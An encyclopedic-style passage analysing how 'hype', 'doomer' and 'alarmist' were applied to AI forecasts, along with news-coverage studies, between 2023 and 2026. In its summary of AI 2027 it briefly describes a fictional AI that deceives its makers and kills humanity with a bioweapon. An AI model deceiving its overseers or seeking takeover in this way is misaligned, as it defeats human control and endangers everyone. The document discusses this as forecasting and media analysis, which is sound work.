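# "Hype", "doomer" and "alarmist" as labels for forecasts of rapid AI progress in media and policy, 2023–2026

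## What "hype", "doomer" and "alarmist" mean, and the forecasts they were applied to

Journalists, columnists and politicians have often used "hype", "doomer" and "alarmist" to describe forecasts of rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and the people who make them. This became more common after November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and predictions that had mostly circulated among specialists reached a general audience. Each label both classifies and judges a forecast or forecaster.

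Most of the forecasts concern human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and some of the disputes depend on which one is used. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Many forecasters also expect a takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement. A fast takeoff would last months or a few years. Timelines and takeoff forecasts are capability forecasts, which are claims about what AI will be able to do by some date. A catastrophe forecast is a claim about how likely AI is to cause disaster, whatever the date. People often state it as a P(doom), their probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable.

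### The forecasts

Much of the labelling was aimed at four documents. The earliest, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By early May, 27,565 people had signed. The letter gives no date for AGI and no probability of disaster, though it describes current systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". It did not call for an end to AI research, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) made this explicit nine days after the letter. One signatory, the software engineer Grady Booch, put his P(doom) at about zero in December 2023, so signing the letter is weak evidence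 that someone expects AI to cause a catastrophe.

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published the second document, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most advanced systems. This statement also put no date or number on the risk.

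In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired that April, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. In the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He based this on counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms had added about as much again. Four more years of both trends would give roughly a ten-thousandfold gain, but Aschenbrenner expected nearer a hundred-thousandfold. His best guess for algorithms was a hundredfold, so hardware would have to supply a thousandfold. He rated that as plausible, and a hundredfold gain from hardware as very likely. He added further gains from "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and turning chatbots into agents that carry out tasks by themselves.

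He used the term AGI loosely. The chapter's central claim is that models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, but elsewhere in it he wrote of drop-in replacements for remote workers. In a critical reply, *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) took the forecast to cover complex knowledge work in general, at or above the human level. That is a much stronger claim about 2027, so a reader could judge the same forecast right on one definition and wrong on the other.

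The fourth document, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), presents its forecast as a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. OpenBrain automates coding, its AI takes over AI research, and the AI goes from human level to superintelligence (AI far beyond any human) within about a year. The website's summary has superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027, while one co-author's account, *Introducing AI 2027*, puts it in early 2028. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues with an AI that has been deceiving its makers, and the AI kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, outside researchers help catch the deception, a committee of company leaders and officials ends up in control of a loyal superintelligence, and rapid growth and prosperity follow.

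In November 2025 Kokotajlo and the other writers added a note to the site explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the year by which a forecaster gives even odds of AGI having arrived. The summary "they predicted AGI in 2027" obscures the fact that a forecaster can name 2027 as the most likely year and still think AGI will more likely than not come after it.

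### Hype

Calling a forecast "hype" means claiming that it exaggerates what AI can do or soon will do, often because someone gains from the exaggeration. One can check for exaggeration by comparing the forecast with what AI systems actually do, but showing that someone exaggerated for gain requires evidence about their motives.

*The New Atlantis* reported in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* that Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essays. This is a clear conflict of interest and a good reason to check his arithmetic. It does not show that the arithmetic is wrong, because someone who sincerely believed it would also want to start such a fund.

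*AI 2027* opens by noting that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and that readers would be tempted to dismiss this as hype. "It is not just hype", Kokotajlo and colleagues replied, adding that they had no desire to hype AI themselves. Their summary of 2025 lists "continued hype" as one feature of the year, next to unreliable AI agents and enormous spending. Their position was that companies do exaggerate, but that superintelligence could still arrive by the end of the decade.

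### Alarmist

An alarmist is somebody whose warnings go beyond the evidence. Critics applied the word to people who warned about AI well before ChatGPT. In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank in Washington, announced the nominees for its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for opponents of innovation. They included "alarmists" touting "an artificial intelligence apocalypse", with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking named as examples (ITIF, 2015). In January 2016 ITIF announced that the alarmists had won with 27 percent of a public vote, ahead of nine other nominees (ITIF, 2016). The same day, a British newspaper used the phrase in quotation marks in a headline, *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* (Bolton, 2016).

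ITIF's reasons have surprisingly little to do with evidence. Robert Atkinson, its president, said that doomsday scenarios spook policymakers and the public and so erode support for research. He granted that neither man was really a Luddite, and that hardly anyone invested more than Musk in advancing AI. But in its announcement ITIF assumed, without argument, that the danger is small, and complained about the effects of saying otherwise. A blog post at ACM Ubiquity, *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, called the awards dumb.

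In December 2016, the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow wrote about "AI Alarmism" on Boing Boing, calling the idea of an apocalyptic, self-programming superintelligence "evidence-free". He was recommending a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One of Cegłowski's objections is that multiplying an astronomical number of future lives by a tiny probability of saving them can make almost any strange course of action seem worthwhile. That is a serious point about how to reason from enormous stakes, but it has no bearing on when AI will reach a given level. In 2016, people used "alarmist" in response to forecasts of catastrophe, and neither Doctorow's post nor ITIF's announcement disputes a particular date.

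Five years later the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, listed insults that people in his field had received. He declared his bias in the paper, and his P(doom) is above 99.9%, but the list is a useful record. It includes "alarmism", with Doctorow as the source, and "luddite", with ITIF as the source. It also includes "hype", which shows that critics were already using the word for warnings of danger as well as for sales talk. "Doom-and-gloom", "fearmongers", "technopanic" and "AI Apocalypsarians" are on the list, but "doomer" is not.

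### Doomer

"Hype" can describe a claim and "alarmist" a warning, but "doomer" always refers to a person, one whom the speaker classes as a believer in catastrophe. Merriam-Webster's entry, last updated in July 2025, defines a doomer as "an extreme pessimist", either in general or about an issue such as AI or the climate, and often one who thinks that nothing can be done. The dictionary also records the older senses of a judge who pronounced sentence and, later, a person who foretold bad outcomes. The playwright Robert Greene used the word for Ate, the Greek goddess of ruin, in the late sixteenth century.

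The modern word "doomer" comes from the internet. In the 2000s people used web forums to discuss peak oil, the point at which world oil production would start to fall for good, and the social collapse they thought would follow. A Canadian newspaper reported in 2008 that "doomer" was in use on these forums. Some doomers were resigned to collapse, and others were stocking up on supplies. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew a family of cartoon characters with names modelled on "boomer", including the Doomer, a man in his twenties who had "simply stopped trying". The following year the novelist Jonathan Franzen helped to popularise the term offline with a *New Yorker* essay arguing that the world could no longer avert climate catastrophe.

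For most of its history, "doomer" has implied something close to giving up, which makes the word a bad fit for AI. Merriam-Webster's own example is a sentence from the technology site Ars Technica about critics who labelled the prominent backers of a California bill to regulate AI "AI doomers". Those backers presumably thought the bill might help.

There is also the question of how pessimistic one has to be. An explainer with the title *What is an "AI doomer"?* separates three views that can earn somebody the name:

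- Extinction from AI is plausible enough to act on, even if prevention means giving up other things. Many AI researchers and heads of AI companies hold this view, and the 2023 extinction statement expresses it.
- Extinction is highly probable, though still worth trying to prevent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades, think this.
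- Extinction is inevitable, and there is no point in trying. This is the climate and 4chan sense, and few people hold it about AI.

The gap between the first two senses is very wide. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe outcome within a hundred years; the mean was 14.4%. Whether 5% is "plausible enough to act on" depends on the reader, but most people would take precautions against a 5% chance of dying. In the loosest sense of the word, then, about half of the respondents were doomers, but very few were if the threshold is 80%. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has proposed replacing "doomer" with four clearer terms, which have not caught on. They range from "AGI risk fractionalists" (below 2%) through "AGI-wary" and "AGI-alarmed" to "AGI-grim" (above 80%).

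### The argument over the word in 2023

In 2023 Ruby Bloom, who helped run a web forum where people had argued about AI risk for years, wrote a post against using the word "doomer" at all. Bloom's main worry was that the word sounds like a fixed trait or membership of a tribe, and people defend their tribes. Someone who says "Given the evidence I have, I believe X" can revise that belief next month. Bloom added that outsiders had mostly imposed the name, often as mockery, and that it was ambiguous. Bloom had assumed it meant a P(doom) above 80% or so, but asked around at a party and found that people meant different things by it. Bloom suggested spelling out the belief in question, or saying "AI pessimist" where a short name is unavoidable.

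One commenter objected that people would use some name for a movement spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political program, and that the movement had failed to supply one. The commenter said "AI safety" no longer worked because Yudkowsky had disowned it as the name of a different group with different concerns, and his replacement, "AI notkilleveryoneism", had not caught on. The commenter preferred a rude name to an inaccurate one.

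Commenters also objected to "AI pessimist". Another commenter pointed out that Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender are about as pessimistic as anyone about what AI companies are doing, yet both harshly criticize the extinction argument. A third wanted a word for a cluster of beliefs associated with MIRI, of which pessimism was only one. Others agreed with Bloom and went further. One wrote that the purpose of such a name is to make an argument easy to ignore, and that the right response is to stop taking the person who uses it seriously.

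The commenters who defended the word made a practical point that Bloom never fully answered. People will use some short name, and complaining about the current one will not get rid of it. But the commenters did not show that the current name refers to a definite group, and the answers at Bloom's party suggest that it doesn't.

One commenter also imagined critics replying that the worriers had started the name-calling with "AI Risk Deniers". Another doubted that anyone had used that term, but Yampolskiy had used it in print since 2015, although only the critics' label for the worriers entered the dictionary. He modelled the term on climate change denial. In the 2021 paper, he applied "denial" to people who dismiss risks from existing systems, but accepted "skepticism" as a reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligence, where the evidence is weaker.

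### Soon or late, benign or dangerous

People who use "doomer" for a cluster of beliefs usually mean at least that very capable AI is coming soon and that it will be dangerous. The two beliefs often go together, but a person can hold one without the other.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written of aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" and of the "glorious future" it would bring. The Substack writer daveshap, in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, accepts that AI has accelerated but sees no sign that it is becoming more dangerous. He calls the people behind a forecast of AI takeover by 2027 "Doomers" and objects that they treat fast AI as automatically dangerous. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disputes forecasts of what AI will be able to do. He looked at predictions that machines would take 90% or more of the jobs in various physical occupations,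 found no realistic demonstrations of robots doing the work, and concluded that mistaken predictions were making people afraid of things that would not happen.

The remaining combination, late and dangerous, gets the least attention. Yampolskiy supplies the argument for it in his reply to the objection that superintelligence is hundreds of years away. Safety methods might take even longer to develop than the AI, he wrote, in which case a distant date is no reason to put off the work. (He does not himself think that the date is distant.)

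| | Benign | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Soon** | Altman's "glorious future"; daveshap on AI that speeds up without growing more dangerous | The race ending of AI 2027 |
| **Late** | Brooks on mistaken predictions and needless fear | The reply by Yampolskiy to the objection that superintelligence is too far off |

The table sorts statements better than it sorts people. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, and *AI 2027* could go in either box of its row because its two endings follow from the same capability forecast. By definition, "hype" is the natural criticism of anything in the top row, and "doomer" and "alarmist" are the natural criticisms of anything on the right, so none of the three fits Brooks.

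Some invented numbers show how far a timeline and a P(doom) can come apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving later in the century. Suppose also that she puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if it arrives early and 30% if it arrives late. Then

P(doom) = (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.35

If 2030 passes without AGI, the early-AGI scenario no longer applies and her P(doom) falls from 35% to 30%. Her critics can fairly say that AGI is taking longer than she thought it might, but the delay barely changes her catastrophe forecast. If AGI does arrive by 2030, her P(doom) rises only to 40%, so being right about the date is weak evidence that she is right about the danger. If researchers find that advanced AI is easy to control and she cuts both catastrophe figures to 2%, her P(doom) drops to 2%, but her 50% estimate for AGI by 2030 doesn't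 change.

This depends on her assumption that extra time helps only a little. If the late figure were 5% instead of 30%, her P(doom) would start at 22.5% and fall to 5% after a missed date, so evidence against short timelines would be very good news. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what people would do with the extra years. Yampolskiy assumes in his reply that they might not be enough. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has more faith in them. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 he was promoting a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", on the grounds that a slower pace would make the safety problems less severe.

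P(doom) figures also measure different things, which people who quote them side by side seldom check. In 2023 Bengio gave a figure of about 20%, based on a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade and a somewhat better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. The same year Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, estimated a chance of about 50% that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. If human-level AI turns out to be thirty years away, Bengio's estimate would need revising, but Christiano's could stay at 50% because his ten years begin when powerful AI is built.

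## What counts and codings of news coverage show

Technologists and media researchers make opposite complaints about AI coverage. Nielsen, who then directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that people in the industry privately described it as relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". He thought the research showed the opposite, citing a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and coauthors of 30 published studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

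If newspapers mostly repeated company promises, "hype" was a fair word for the coverage, though not necessarily for any particular forecast. If they mostly ran extinction warnings, critics who said "alarmist" had many warnings to criticize. Researchers check claims about coverage with content analysis, sorting a sample of texts by fixed rules and counting the results.

### Before ChatGPT

The older studies mostly support Nielsen. In 2018 a Reuters Institute team found that industry products, initiatives or announcements prompted nearly 60% of British news articles about AI. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The Brause review dates from 2023, so its 30 studies can have included little of the coverage that followed ChatGPT's release.

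*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before the boom. All had AI in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whether it dwelt more on the drawbacks of AI or the benefits. Agreement between the coders was good, with Krippendorff's alpha generally above 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

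Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. That lead comes from the *Journal*, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles and leaned positive by 58% to 27%. The *Post* leaned negative by 50% to 29%, and the *Times* leaned slightly negative. Weighting the three papers equally narrows the lead to roughly 42% to 40%.

Coverage varied much more with the choice of sources. Benefits dominated in 71% of the 52 articles that quoted only people invested in the AI product under discussion, and in 12% of the 41 that quoted no such person. Some of this gap probably reflects the choice of story, since a reporter covering a product launch will call the company and a reporter covering police facial recognition may not. Still, the gap fits the older picture of positive coverage that follows business.

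Vicsek and colleagues called the coverage cautious because they found little hype in it. They defined hype as grandiose positive expectations (AI as revolutionary, or comparable to fire or electricity) combined with rising media attention. Few articles used grandiose language, and those that did usually limited it to a sentence or two connected with someone from the industry. Media attention had dipped between a peak in 2019 and the surge of 2023. Statements that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common than hype, and most articles contained neither.

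The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) almost never appeared, and the articles that used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic and as a source of hype. All three newspapers also used the word "hype" for inflated expectations of AI. So at least one of the three labels was in use before ChatGPT, and some journalists had already applied it to talk of AGI. Vicsek and colleagues describe this use of the word but don't count it. Their coding of hype covers only positive expectations, so it excludes forecasts of extinction.

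### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's launch with coverage in the six months after it. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*, and pulled out the 49,120 sentences that mention AI. Software then tagged each sentence with the kinds of situation its words describe. For example, the verb "warn" triggers the tag Warning.

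The share of Warning tags tripled after the launch, and the share of articles with at least one danger-related tag rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two annotators read 400 danger-related sentences, half from each period, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger, helped against it, or neither. One annotator judged AI to be the source in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the change came from sentences about specific abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share of danger-related sentences about vague or very broad threats from AI also roughly doubled, to a bit under a third.

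Volume changed far more than content did. The sites' combined output in the sample rose from 132 articles a month before the launch to 842 after. Multiplying by the shares above gives about 50 danger-related articles a month before and about 377 after. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317, so more than four-fifths of the increase came from the overall growth in AI news. The two periods are also hard to compare because they contain different mixes of outlets. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months, and the Indian sites had very few from that period.

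Ryazanov and colleagues concluded that the narrative had become "much more alarmist", but their counts do not establish this, because counting warnings does not reveal whether they went beyond the evidence. The count would also have risen if the dangers had grown, and the researchers note that accessible text generators made new kinds of fraud possible. The Warning tag does not distinguish a journalist's own view from a report of someone else's. "Experts warn of extinction" and "Ignore the experts who warn of extinction" would both receive it. The sample runs to May 31, 2023, so it covers the release of the pause letter and the day after the extinction statement, and some of the extra warnings were presumably news about those two documents.

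In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, a Dutch team (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) tested the stronger claim that the press and public were entering a moral panic. Sociologists define this as a short burst of concern and hostility out of proportion to the actual threat. The team gathered 2,056 Dutch news articles from January to October 2023 that mention ChatGPT. A language model rated each sentence about ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive, and its ratings agreed fairly well with a human coder's on a test set of 100 (alpha 0.78). Over the same months, the team repeatedly surveyed a panel of Dutch adults, with 1,212 usable respondents at the start of the year and 750 by the autumn.

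Dubèl and colleagues reported no clear sign of a panic over ChatGPT, which should have brought rising attention and a darker tone. Attention rose at first and then fell, the average tone stayed flat, and the proportion of negative sentences fell slightly. Respondents came to think slightly better of ChatGPT's effect on society. Those exposed to more news about ChatGPT heard of it sooner, but exposure to negative coverage did not predict a more negative opinion. The conclusion seems right insofar as a panic means rising concern. The study did not measure whether concern was out of proportion to the danger, which would require an independent estimate of how dangerous the technology is. Its search also missed articles about extinction that did not name ChatGPT.

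João Magalhães and Rik Smit, of the universities of Manchester and Groningen, studied AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, journalists treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as open. Writers at all three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks that presenting AI as inevitable served the big technology companies, and that the papers should have given more room to people who want to resist it. The university's account gives themes but no counts, so it doesn't show how often any of this happened. The theme of inevitability is still useful because a reporter can write as if AI will certainly transform everything while scoffing at every date anyone proposes.

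### How much of the coverage was about extinction

Killer robots are less common in pictures accompanying AI news than complaints about the coverage imply. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images from German print articles about AI, published in 2019 and in 2022–23, and found that people were the main subject more often than robots.

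The best figure for text comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos's *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which draws on 42,853 English-language articles published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 articles that reported a negative impact of AI, summarise the impacts and sort them into categories. Two of them hand-coded 1,060 of the summaries to check the model's work.

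Existential risk, coded to include extinction, loss of control and AI whose aims conflict with human interests, appeared in 7.24% of the articles that discussed negative impacts of AI. That is about 1,180 articles, or under 3% of all those the team retrieved. Societal risks such as job losses and election fakery appeared in 50.6% of the articles on negative impacts, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. On these figures, AI news covered risks such as job losses, privacy and deepfakes far more often than extinction.

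Outlets that a media-rating site classes as right-biased mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of these articles, against 6.8% for left-biased ones. This 2.3-point gap could easily come from errors in GPT-4o's coding. GPT-4o matched the human coders only moderately well, with an average score of 0.60 out of 1 across categories. Allaham and colleagues kept the six categories in which it caught at least 70% of the relevant cases, but in some of those about a third of its assignments disagreed with the human coding.

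The sorting worked better in a second study by the same three researchers, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), where GPT-4o scored 0.90 against 300 hand-coded impacts. The study covered the same period in six countries (the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa) and used seven risk categories from an MIT repository. The researchers also compared 7,893 US articles by the outlet's political leaning. Right-biased outlets wrote more than left-biased ones about malicious use of AI (43.1% of their articles against 36.2%) and about discrimination and toxic content (36.1% against 24.9%), but less about economic and environmental harm (25.7% against 36.7%).

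The third of these differences sounds like ordinary partisanship, and the examples explain the second, which is more surprising. What the researchers call "politicized language" includes complaints from both sides. Right-biased outlets complained of discrimination against conservatives and of the government misusing AI to "make AI woke". Left-biased outlets complained of lenders' algorithms that turn down applicants of color and of AI used to "push far-right agenda on social media".

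Allaham and colleagues saw no such politicized wording in the category that contains extinction forecasts, AI system safety, failures and limitations. They saw only a difference of emphasis, with left-biased outlets writing about unreliable chatbots with flimsy guardrails and right-biased outlets writing about AI that might annihilate humankind. The category is awkward to use here because it combines the claim that AI is too weak to trust with the claim that it will be strong enough to kill us, and someone who calls the second claim "hype" may well be arguing for the first.

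Only one of these studies coded who was making the argument. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, found 74 opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Three academics divided the articles among themselves and classed each as concerned with long-term risk, short-term risk or no risk. Eleven fell in the long-term group. Academics wrote eight of these, academics and industry authors co-wrote two, and an industry author wrote one. No politician or computer scientist wrote any of them. One mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the eleven, so the count for mathematicians partly reflects one person's output.

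Their categories also show how easily a coding scheme can be biased toward one side of a debate. Bruinsma and colleagues defined short-term risks as concrete problems here and now, and long-term risks as hypothetical scenarios or existential threats. They coded one article as long-term even though it argued that ChatGPT was only a small step away from AGI, which is a very short timeline. Under this scheme, a forecast of catastrophe in 2027 counts as long-term because it predicts a catastrophe, so the coding mixes up when something will happen with how bad it will be.

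### Why the results do not contradict each other

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies cover different periods. Most of the research behind the "largely positive" verdict describes the 2010s, when AI was covered as business news. Vicsek and colleagues studied a lull. Ryazanov and colleagues measured a sharp change in tone between two half-years, while Dubèl and colleagues started counting in January 2023, presumably after much of that change, and asked whether the tone kept getting worse. Both could be right, since tone can darken sharply in one winter and then stay level.

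The studies also have few outlets in common. Ryazanov and colleagues dropped *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, two of the three papers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, because they require subscriptions. Allaham and colleagues lost most of the articles they had located to paywalls and dead links, about three-quarters in the larger study and more than four-fifths in the smaller. The press that policymakers read may have treated AI quite differently from the press that most people read for free, and no study here covers both in the same way.

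The studies also differ in what they count as one case, so their totals can differ even for the same coverage. For example, a cheerful article about a new hospital tool might include one doctor's warning that it could leak patient data. Vicsek and colleagues would probably code the article as mainly about benefits. Ryazanov and colleagues would tag the sentence containing the warning as a Warning, provided it mentions AI. Allaham and colleagues would count the whole article as reporting a privacy risk.

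Both complaints in Nielsen's essay have some support. Coverage before ChatGPT leaned toward industry and its benefits, and coverage afterwards discussed danger much more. The complaint about killer robots has weaker support, because most of the dangers discussed were everyday ones.

### What nobody has counted

None of these studies shows which forecaster received which label. The researchers coded tone, topic or type of risk, and Bruinsma and colleagues also coded the author's profession. The largest project has the same limit. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used topic models, which group words that appear in similar contexts, to analyze 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024. They paired these with 1.4 million Twitter posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals, and identified whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of the main disputes.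 Topic models could show "doomer" appearing near "pause", but not who called whom a doomer.

No one seems to have published a count of "AI doomer" in news archives either. Such a count would be easy to make and useful for dating the word's spread, but it would reveal little about how writers use it. A search would return columnists who use the word in earnest, people who apply it to themselves, and articles like Ruby Bloom's that argue against using it at all. Searches for "alarmist" and "hype" would be less useful still, since both words are common in stories unrelated to AI.

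An invented example shows what a better coding would need to record. In June 2025, a newspaper runs a column headlined "The doomers move the date again". The columnist reports that Dana Reyes, who left an AI company to run a safety nonprofit, gives a 50% chance that AI will do all the work of a software engineer by the end of 2028, and a 20% chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. The columnist calls Reyes a doomer without giving a reason. A professor tells the columnist that the 2028 date is hype, because current coding agents fail on long projects. Near the end, the columnist mentions that the head of an AI company expects the same ability by the same year, and calls him bullish.

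The 27-country scheme would count this article as one that mentions an existential risk. The Swedish scheme would probably classify it as a piece about long-term risk. The Dutch team would have excluded it because it never mentions ChatGPT. None of the three would record that two people in the article made the same capability forecast and only one of them was given a label.

To record that, coders should work with single forecasts instead of whole articles. Each row in the data would pair one forecast with one label, and a forecast that drew no label would get a row of its own. A label for a person would count against every forecast by that person in the article. The invented column then produces four rows:

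| Forecaster | Forecast | Label | Who applied it | Aimed at | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes, nonprofit | Capability: 50% by end of 2028 | "Doomer" | Columnist | Person | None |
| Reyes, nonprofit | Capability: 50% by end of 2028 | "Hype" | Professor | Claim | Evidence: agents fail on long projects |
| Reyes, nonprofit | Catastrophe: 20% this century | "Doomer" | Columnist | Person | None |
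| Company head, sells AI | Capability: by end of 2028, no probability | None | – | – | – |

Coders would also record the definition each forecast uses (here, all the work of a software engineer) and whether the writer asserts, reports or rejects the label. If they didn't record the writer's stance, the line "It is not just hype" in *AI 2027* would be counted as an accusation of hype. Two people should code every article independently and check their agreement the way Vicsek and colleagues did.

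The sample has to start from forecasts. A search for the labels would find Reyes but miss the company head, and without the unlabelled cases no one can calculate how often a given kind of forecaster gets labelled. The search should also cover forecasts of slow progress, to see whether the wrong ones get labels too. The sample also has to be large. At the rate in the 27-country study, 208 articles would include about six that mention existential risk. If one in ten articles that mention it used a label, which is a guess, even the full 42,853 would yield only about 120 labelled cases. Adding capability forecasts would help, but software would still have to find the articles before people could read them.

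A second group of coders would score the forecasts for accuracy. They would see the wording and the date but not the forecaster's name or the label, so their opinions of Reyes could not affect the score. They could not use the outcome of the 2028 forecast, because the columnist could not have known it in June 2025. But the columnist could have looked up how earlier predictions by Reyes and the company head had turned out by then. If the labels depended on accuracy, they should have gone mainly to people with poor records at the time of writing.

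A count of labels should compare speakers who made the same forecast. Suppose 100 mentions of the 2028 coding forecast came from nonprofit researchers and 100 from company heads, with "doomer" attached to 40 of the first group and three of the second. The forecast date could not explain the difference, since it is the same for both groups, but warnings of danger might, because nonprofit researchers probably attach a catastrophe forecast to their timelines more often than executives do. A fair test would therefore use only articles in which both kinds of speaker also warned of disaster. Some such articles should exist, since company heads also signed the extinction statement.

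## The reasons journalists and columnists gave for the labels

Journalists and columnists who used these labels usually gave at least one of five reasons: people who warn about AI gain from the fear, the warnings distract from present harms, the media reward panic, nobody can test the claims, and donors with an agenda pay for the coverage. Only the argument about testing is directly about whether a forecast is any good. The others are about the people who make or publish the forecast, or about its side effects.

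### Motive

In *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published in Techdirt in April 2023, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt accused two groups of profiting from fear. She argued that company heads such as Sam Altman used it as advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. She thought worse of campaigners such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, who she said had nothing else to sell. Her argument about company heads drew on Brian Merchant, the technology columnist of the *Los Angeles Times*, who had written two weeks earlier that nobody gained more than OpenAI from public belief in its product's power.

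The argument is that companies gain when the public finds their products frighteningly powerful, and people drift toward claims that benefit them, so readers should discount such claims when they come from companies. The premise about gain is plausible, and *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists several ways companies could benefit. Warnings of extinction could impress investors and recruits, lead to rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow, and let a company call for regulation of hypothetical systems while avoiding regulation of the ones it sells.

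Some of the evidence fits less well with the idea that AI companies used fear as advertising. Weiss-Blatt quotes Altman describing in 2016 how he had stocked up on guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, in a conversation about ways the world might end, including an attack by AI. This was six years before ChatGPT, and the stockpile suggests that he probably believes at least some of what he says about disasters. By late 2025 OpenAI also seemed to find gloomy coverage a nuisance. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that the company and its allies were trying to make press coverage of their industry less bleak. They would have had little reason to do this if fear were such good advertising. Fear may have helped in 2023, when OpenAI wanted attention, and stopped helping once governments began to consider rules.

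The main reply, which also applied to Aschenbrenner's investment fund, is that a motive is a reason to check a claim but does not refute it. If Altman would warn of extinction whether or not he believed in it, his warning is not evidence of either danger or safety. A speaker's motive matters less when readers can check the reasons given. The extinction statement gave no argument, so readers had only the signatories' word for it, and it was fair to ask about their interests. Aschenbrenner's essays contain arithmetic that readers can redo without trusting him.

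Many of the people who warned were also not selling chatbots. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton had left Google by the time he signed. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), whose review is hostile to most research on AI and human extinction, concede that "well-acclaimed scientists" are among those raising the alarm.

The same argument applies to people who dismiss the danger. In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt quotes two Meta employees. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist at the time, compared "AI doomism" to an apocalyptic religion, and the other employee vouched for the industry's work on safety. Meta stood to gain from light regulation, but Weiss-Blatt doesn't ask about its motives.

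### Distraction

Matteo Wong put the distraction argument in the title of a June 2023 *Atlantic* article, "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy". The same year, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna asked readers of *Scientific American* to focus on real harm instead of "End-of-Humanity Hype", and an editorial in *Nature* made a similar request.

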